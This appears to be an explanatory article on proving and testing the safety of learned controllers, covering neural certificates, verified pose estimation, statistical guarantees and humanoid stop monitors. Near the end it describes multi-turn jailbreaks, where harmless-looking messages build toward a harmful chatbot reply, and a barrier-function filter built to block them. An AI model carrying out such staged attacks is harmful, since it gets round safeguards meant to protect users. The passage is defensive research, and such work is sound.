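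It may also be possible to avoid neural certificates. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), Cao, Song and colleagues had a language model propose a formula as the certificate and, where needed, a control rule. Logic solvers then tried to prove the required conditions or find a violation. If they could do neither, a language model wrote a proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The language model's mistakes don't compromise the result, because a certificate is accepted only with a valid proof.

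This system verified 81 of 105 problems, including eight of 14 new high-dimensional ones. Earlier tools verified 19 of the 51 problems they could handle, and only 11 of those certificates remained valid after Cao and colleagues removed approximations such as ignoring states close to equilibrium. They also argue that researchers have tended to choose benchmarks that suit their solvers, which is a reason for caution about any perfect score. Their own certificates cover one fixed control rule for each system, while a safety filter must correct whatever a learned controller proposes, which is harder.

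### Verifying what a camera reports

All these certificates take the robot's state as given. A neural network may estimate that state from camera images, and Liu's lab has also worked on verifying this step. In a 2025 paper, Xusheng Luo, Liu and colleagues certified a system that estimates an object's position and orientation, together called its pose. A network finds chosen points on the object, called keypoints, in the image, and a geometric calculation then works out the pose from them.

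To certify the network, an engineer decides how large an error in the pose is acceptable. A sensitivity analysis converts this into a limit on how far each keypoint may move in the image. Luo and colleagues treat every pixel as a possible location for the keypoint, which turns the requirement into a classification problem that existing verifiers can handle. They also replace some of the network's operations with ones that are easier to verify. According to the Intelligent Control Lab, the main parts of the method are sound and complete under certain conditions, meaning that they never certify a false requirement and can prove every true one.

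The proof covers the convex hull of a chosen set of images, meaning every weighted average of them. This suits changes in lighting, because averages of a dim photograph and a bright one look much like photographs taken in intermediate light. It suits movement less well, because averaging two photographs of an object in different positions gives two faint copies of it instead of one object halfway between. The images would have to be close together for the convex hull to represent a moving camera well.

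Such a certificate could supply an assumption the controller's proof needs. If it guaranteed that the measured distance to an obstacle was wrong by at most 5 centimetres, the wheeled robot could keep 1.05 metres away instead of one metre. But the guarantee applies only to variations on the chosen images, and glare or an unfamiliar background could put the next image outside that range.

### Choosing what to prove

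Liu acknowledged this limitation in 2023, in slides that end by noting gaps between the problems verifiers can solve and the ones that need verifying. Her example is a network that recognises pandas. A verifier can prove that small changes to a particular panda photograph won't alter the network's answer. Ideally, it would prove that the network recognises every image of a panda, but nobody has a mathematical definition of that set.

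The property that is easy to state is sometimes the wrong one. In a 2021 workshop paper, Ruixuan Liu and Changliu Liu trained a network to tell from a worker's movements whether they were reaching for something or assembling it. A common way to make such a network robust is to add slightly altered copies of each training example with the original label, so that small changes in the movements don't affect the answer.

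After 500 passes through the data, the robustly trained network and an ordinary one were both about 82% accurate. After 5,000, the ordinary network was still 81.55% accurate, but the robustly trained one had fallen to 58.52%. A small change in a movement can reflect a change of intention, so the method had been training the network on wrong labels. The same method improved accuracy on handwritten digits, where altering a few pixels rarely turns one digit into another.

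To solve this, they used the verifier to find altered movements that changed the network's answer, then asked a human expert whether the original label still applied. Accuracy rose to 92.03%, but the method required more computation and the expert's time. This is a good use of verification, but the improvement came from the expert's judgement about what the network should do.

### The case for statistical guarantees

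Some researchers think such proofs are the wrong goal. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that existing work "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees". They write that real environments are too uncertain and that learned components often lack a specification to verify. They say methods based on bounds can handle at most about 10,000 hidden neurons, while the networks in use had millions. They also doubt that a perfect network exists for any real application, because failures are so easy to find.

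They propose statistical guarantees of the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

which means that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the network's error rate in use is no higher than ε. A separate program monitors the network. It groups past decisions into boxes of similar cases, accepts a new decision if it resembles ones that were right, and rejects it if it resembles ones that were wrong. The guarantee depends on how reliable each box is and how often new cases fall inside one. Bensalem and colleagues leave the combination of these two figures to future work.

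Their objection is strongest for perception. Liu makes much the same point with the panda example, and the pose certificate covers only a small part of what a camera might record. The objection is weaker for safety certificates, where the requirement is clear, such as staying a metre away, and small networks can be enough. The Munich results are complete proofs about neural certificates, so the claim that provable guarantees cannot be achieved is too strong if it includes guarantees about a stated model. The claim is fair for a robot in the world, where the model and the sensors can both be wrong.

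Statistical guarantees have the same limits as the tests Liu criticises, since they need many trials and hold only in conditions like those of the trials. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their guarantee is weaker than a deterministic one.

The two approaches can work together, and Liu's Intelligent Control Lab has used both. For robots that are hard to model, the lab developed a method that aims for probabilistic safety guarantees. One could also prove that the controller is safe whenever the measured distance is accurate to within 10 centimetres, then use data to estimate how often the error is larger. If the error were larger in one encounter in 10,000, a robot that passed people a thousand times a day would have an encounter not covered by the proof about once every ten days.

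This estimate covers only perception. Bensalem and colleagues point out that failures in different components can be correlated. Rain, for example, can blur a camera's view and also make the floor slippery.

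## Experiments on humanoid robots and language models

The Munich group's complete proofs cover systems far simpler than a humanoid. For humanoids, Liu's lab trains networks to predict danger or relaxes its safety conditions, then measures how well the result works. The lab has also applied its methods to chatbots. Liu co-authored five such studies from 2025 and 2026, and all five rely on tests for their main safety claims.

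### Predicting the worst that will happen

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safety signal ℓ, which is positive when the robot violates a requirement and zero or negative otherwise. For balance, ℓ turns positive when the robot's body tilts more than 45 degrees or its base drops below 20 centimetres. The safety value *V* of a state is the highest ℓ the robot will reach from that state under its current controller. Just after a hard push, a robot may still be upright, with ℓ negative, but if it is bound to fall, *V* is already positive. The states with *V* at or below zero are forward invariant by definition, so an exactly known *V* would be a safety certificate.

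The simplest way to learn *V* looks one step ahead. The worst signal from now on is either the present one or the worst from the next step on:

*V*(now) = max{ℓ(now), *V*(next)}

A network trained this way learns partly from its own estimate for the next state, which makes training unstable. The equation also has false solutions. If ℓ never exceeds 5, a network that gives every state a value of 5 satisfies it. Earlier researchers removed the false solutions with a discount factor, but learning remained slow because information about a fall moves back only one step per round of updates. If the robot takes 50 steps a second and falls two seconds after a push, the fall takes about 100 rounds to affect the estimate for the state just after the push.

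λ-reachability looks a random number of steps ahead, *n*. It takes the highest signal observed over those steps and compares it with the network's estimate for the state that follows. The estimate counts only with probability δ^*n*, so the method relies on it less as it looks further ahead. The average *n* is 1/(1 − λ), which is one step when λ is 0 and 100 steps when λ is 0.99.

Chen and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the gap between any two estimates of *V* by at least a fixed factor. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution. The factor is the average of δ^*n*. When λ and δ are both 0.99, as in the main experiments, the factor is about 0.5, so each full round at least halves the largest distance from the solution. The one-step method with a discount of 0.99 guarantees a reduction of only 1% per round.

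They also prove that the solution approaches the true *V* as λ approaches 1 and is never above *V* for smaller λ, so any error understates the danger. Suppose ℓ is −1 until the robot falls and 1 afterwards. With both parameters at 0.99, the solution is positive only in the last 166 steps before the fall, or about 3.3 seconds, so it counts earlier states as safe even though the robot is going to fall. For most falls after a push, 3.3 seconds is enough warning, but a certificate that errs should overstate the danger.

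These proofs concern the exact update applied to every state. They do not show that a network trained on samples has found the solution, so Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy on a Unitree G1 humanoid in three simulated tasks:

- walking on flat ground
- walking on slopes and stairs, with a scan of the terrain as an extra input
- walking while light balls fly at the robot at 3 to 6 metres per second

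The simulated robot had 37 joints, and the networks took between 123 and 310 numbers as input. Chen and colleagues repeated the first and third tasks on a real G1 with 29 joints, pushing it and throwing balls at it. They also trained the networks for the real robot in simulation.

In the table, warning time is the share of the period before a violation that remained when the first warning came. Missed states are those the network classified as safe but that led to a violation.

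| Test | Warning time, λ-reachability | Warning time, one-step | Missed states, λ-reachability | Missed states, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 99.98% | 22.05% | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 97.92% | 21.94% | 6.49% | 59.68% |
| Flying balls, simulated | 99.40% | 22.61% | 6.12% | 60.47% |
| Flat ground, real | 80.91% | 62.07% | 20.31% | 45.21% |
| Flying balls, real | 73.59% | 13.52% | 30.54% | 72.20% |

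A network that always raised the alarm would score perfectly on both measures, so the error in *V* matters as well. On simulated flat ground, the mean squared error fell from 1.04 with the one-step method to 0.09. With flying balls, it fell only from 0.18 to 0.13.

λ-reachability has a large advantage over the one-step method in simulation, though Chen and colleagues trained for only 2,000 gradient steps there, and more training might have narrowed the gap. The hardware comparison is harder to interpret because λ-reachability had extra training terms, including one for classifying states as safe or unsafe, that the one-step baseline lacked. With λ set to 0, the method looks just one step ahead. This version did about as well as the baseline in simulation, but on the real robot with flying balls it gave 41% of the possible warning time, compared with the baseline's 14%. Some of the improvement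 on hardware therefore probably came from the extra terms.

The labels are also uncertain because *V* covers the whole future, while each recording is finite. Chen and colleagues assume that a robot that is safe at the end of an episode stays safe, and they acknowledge that this can bias the labels. In practice they also limit *n* to 200 steps, and they have not worked out how much bias this adds.

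A higher λ isn't always better. On real flat ground, warning time was longest, at 84%, when λ was 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future harder to predict, while the path of a ball tracked by motion capture stays predictable. Their method only evaluates an existing controller, so it can warn that the robot will fall but doesn't choose an action to prevent the fall.

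### When no action meets every constraint

In crowded spaces, a humanoid may have no action that satisfies its safety filter. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) represents a G1 humanoid with 19 collision spheres and gives each sphere-obstacle pair its own safety index. With 50 obstacles, there are 950 such pairs, plus 29 pairs of body parts that could hit each other.

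These conditions can contradict one another. Suppose a hand is halfway between two shelves 8 centimetres apart, and must stay 5 centimetres from each. The upper shelf's index requires it to move down at half a metre per second, and the lower shelf's index requires it to move up at the same speed. The hand could safely slide out sideways, but no movement satisfies both conditions. In other cases a collision is unavoidable, such as when an obstacle moves towards a robot that has no room to retreat.

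Their projected safe set algorithm works in two stages. It first finds the relaxation of the conditions with the smallest sum of squares that makes some action possible. It then chooses the permitted action closest to the task controller's output. Between the shelves, the first stage relaxes both conditions equally, so the hand moves neither up nor down. The second stage leaves the hand free to slide out.

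Chen and colleagues compared this with two alternatives in eight simulated tasks of 2,000 steps each. Whenever the plain safe set algorithm found no permitted action, it sent the robot the original command, and the robot collided with obstacles. A one-stage version, which weighs safety against the task in a single calculation, did better but sometimes allowed larger violations to track its goals better. Across 54 settings of the weight, it matched the two-stage method only when the weight was well tuned.

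The simulation left out much of what makes humanoids difficult. The robot's joints followed speed commands exactly, and its base was either fixed or moved without simulated walking. On a real G1, an operator wearing a headset guided both arms inside a cabinet and deliberately tried risky movements. The filter prevented collisions, but Chen and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran.

"Instead of aiming for guarantees," they say they want a practical method that violates the conditions as little as possible. Once the algorithm relaxes a condition, nothing bounds the resulting violation, so the proof of forward invariance no longer applies. They explain that they did not try to prove that the conditions are compatible because an earlier method for doing so took more than 1,000 seconds on a problem with four dimensions and two constraints.

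### Predicting whether a humanoid can stop

Liu has warned that even moving a humanoid to a standing pose before cutting the power is not always safe. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, a study by Liu's lab and Siemens, try to predict when it is safe. In the study, a G1 humanoid picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it across the room and puts it down. If someone presses the emergency stop, a fixed controller brings the robot to a standing pose. The controller does not account for the surroundings, so an arm may hit something.

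Sun and colleagues label a state by loading it into a simulator, triggering the stop and recording whether the robot reaches the pose without falling or colliding. They then train a network to predict the outcome. Most states are easy to predict, so their method, PRISM, collects more examples where the current network makes large errors. With 7,339 labelled states, the network recognised 87.9% of unsafe states. Uniform sampling from the same 54 runs needed 12,564 states to reach 89.2%.

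The results depend heavily on the threshold for raising an alarm. In simulation, the most cautious setting detected 99.38% of unsafe states but correctly classified only 62.05% of safe ones, so it would have interrupted the robot in more than a third of the states where it could have stopped safely. A middle setting correctly classified about 94% of each. In a separate test, raising the friction in the simulator cut detection of unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot could trip over its own feet as it braked.

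On five new runs recorded from the real robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. The labels still came from simulated stops starting from the recorded states, so these figures do not measure how often a real stop would succeed.

Sun and colleagues argue that detection above 99% meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, the second of four safety levels used in industry. This claim goes too far, because a safety level applies to the whole protective system, including its sensors, hardware and stopping controller, and to how engineers developed it. The 99.38% detection rate is for one network in simulation. On data from the real robot, the monitor missed about one unsafe state in 17.

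In a later study by another group, *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to stop a robot upright and two networks to predict whether it will succeed. Unless both networks predict success, the robot goes into a damped fall instead. The controller safely stopped a simulated G1 in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that started from poses in recorded human movement.

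One of the two networks learns a one-step value much like the baseline in the λ-reachability study. Given a failed attempt and a successful one, it rated the failed one as more dangerous about 97% of the time. One-step learning can therefore work on a humanoid, at least when the task ends within seconds and simulated data is plentiful.

### Forward invariance in conversations

A chatbot can give a harmful answer after a series of messages that each look harmless. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) treat this as a control problem. The state is a list of numbers that summarises the conversation so far, and the user's next message is the input that changes it. They train one network to model how the state changes and another to predict the chatbot's reply.

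A language model acting as a judge scores the replies in the training conversations, and replies with acceptable scores count as safe. Another network predicts from the conversation state and the user's next message whether the reply will be unsafe. The barrier function is the highest predicted danger over every message the user might reasonably send next, plus a margin. The safe set contains the conversation states where this function is below zero. A conversation that has been harmless so far can therefore be outside the safe set, like the robot that was 1.2 metres from a person but moving too fast to stop in time.

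While the chatbot is in use, a filter blocks any message that the network predicts will lead to an unsafe reply. Hu and colleagues prove that the chatbot stays safe if the barrier function is negative now and remains negative after every message the user might send. The proof assumes that the learned networks describe the conversation correctly. Since nobody can list every possible message, Hu and colleagues train on recorded messages and assume that these are the worst possible. The training therefore aims to meet the theorem's condition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the finished filter is safe.

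Hu and colleagues report that, in tests on several language models, the filter protected better than safety training, safety instructions or small guard models, and better balanced safety, helpfulness and unnecessary refusals. According to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, the barrier was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model than those now in use. This is the chatbot version of model mismatch, since another model may reply differently to the same messages.

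A filter that blocked every message would be perfectly safe, so the hard part is staying useful. But blocking isn't always safe when a language model controls something that keeps moving, because refusing to answer doesn't stop a car that is heading for an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore built ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a better one.

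ReGuard's state is a language model's internal encoding of recent text, such as a description of the road. Its safe set contains the states from which some series of actions avoids failure permanently. People define failure by its consequences, such as hitting an obstacle or going over budget, and a simulator measures how close the system is to failure. A small language model with about a billion parameters learns to predict failure and choose the recovery action.

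Pandya and colleagues tested it in three simulated settings:

- **Driving.** ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. A version that saw the exact state of the road managed 85.2%, and the best general-purpose language model they tried managed 39.5%. ReGuard recognised only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated its own ability to recover.
- **Shopping.** The system could remove five items from a cart to get under a $50 limit. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task.
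- **Advising a driver.** Another language model played the driver. ReGuard's advice raised the rate of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. Its prompt already contained the correct action, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it knew what to do.

Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee. They suggest that statistical methods could add one after training.

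### Safety beyond collisions

Andrea Bajcsy, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist who co-led the ReGuard study, holds that safety means more than avoiding collisions. The title of her 2025 paper with two colleagues describes extending reachability analysis "beyond collision-avoidance". A robot can spill boiling water, or a shopping assistant can empty a bank account, without any collision. The method can cover such failures if someone can measure how close they are. A budget is easy to measure, but a spill may have to be recognised from camera images, which would make the safety requirement itself depend on a learned network.

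The roboticist Preston Culbertson went further in 2026, arguing that for learned policies the specification, the dynamics and the state estimate must also be learned. The proof for the wheeled robot took as given its specification (the one-metre rule), dynamics (the braking rate) and state estimate (the measured distance and speed). If all three are learned, a proof can still show that they are consistent with one another, but checking that they match the world requires data.

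Liu's studies differ in how much they rely on learned models. In the λ-reachability study of balance, people wrote the requirement as a formula, sensors measure the joints, and a physics simulator provides the dynamics for training. In the chatbot defence study, a language model judges what is safe, and neural networks supply the state and the dynamics.

### What the experiments mean for Liu's demand for proof

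This work can be read as weakening Liu's position. Her lab offers mainly tests for humanoids, even though her most direct warnings about people getting hurt concern these robots. Chen, Sun and Liu say that ensuring a robot always has a permitted action in crowded spaces is intractable. The SIL 2 argument goes further by treating a success rate in simulation as grounds for deployment, the kind of inference that conflicts with Liu's distinction between testing and verification.

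The experiments could also be read as a stage before verification. Trying to prove a network correct is useful only once it represents *V* well, and Liu's lab has already verified learned value functions on smaller problems. The humanoid networks are not especially large, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The cautious wording about λ-reachability in Liu's Notre Dame abstract also fits this reading.

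The main obstacle to that next stage is the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the 123 inputs in the flat-ground task once would produce about 10^37 pieces. A verifier would also need bounds on how the robot moves as its feet strike and leave the ground, which are much harder to get than bounds for a car or a drone.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) say formal verification faces severe problems of scale and specification when applied directly to large models. They propose instead to concentrate proofs on the parts that people can specify and check, test the rest, and have a monitor switch to a verified safe controller when necessary. Some learned parts might therefore never be formally verified themselves. Liu's stopping monitor could fit into such a system, although nobody has verified the controller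 it would switch to.

The second reading is more convincing for humanoids than for chatbots. A humanoid's balance has a clear definition and its motion follows known physics, so a proof about a simplified model is at least a well-defined goal. For a chatbot, nobody has mathematically defined a harmful reply or the messages a person might send. Forward invariance is still a useful reason to consider the whole conversation, but it is hard to see what a complete proof would cover.

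The hardware results support Liu's view that good test results are not enough to guarantee safety. In the tests with flying balls, λ-reachability missed 6% of the states that led to a violation in simulation and 31% on the real robot, though the robots and the training also differed. But a proof that the network was correct in the simulator would not have removed that difference either.
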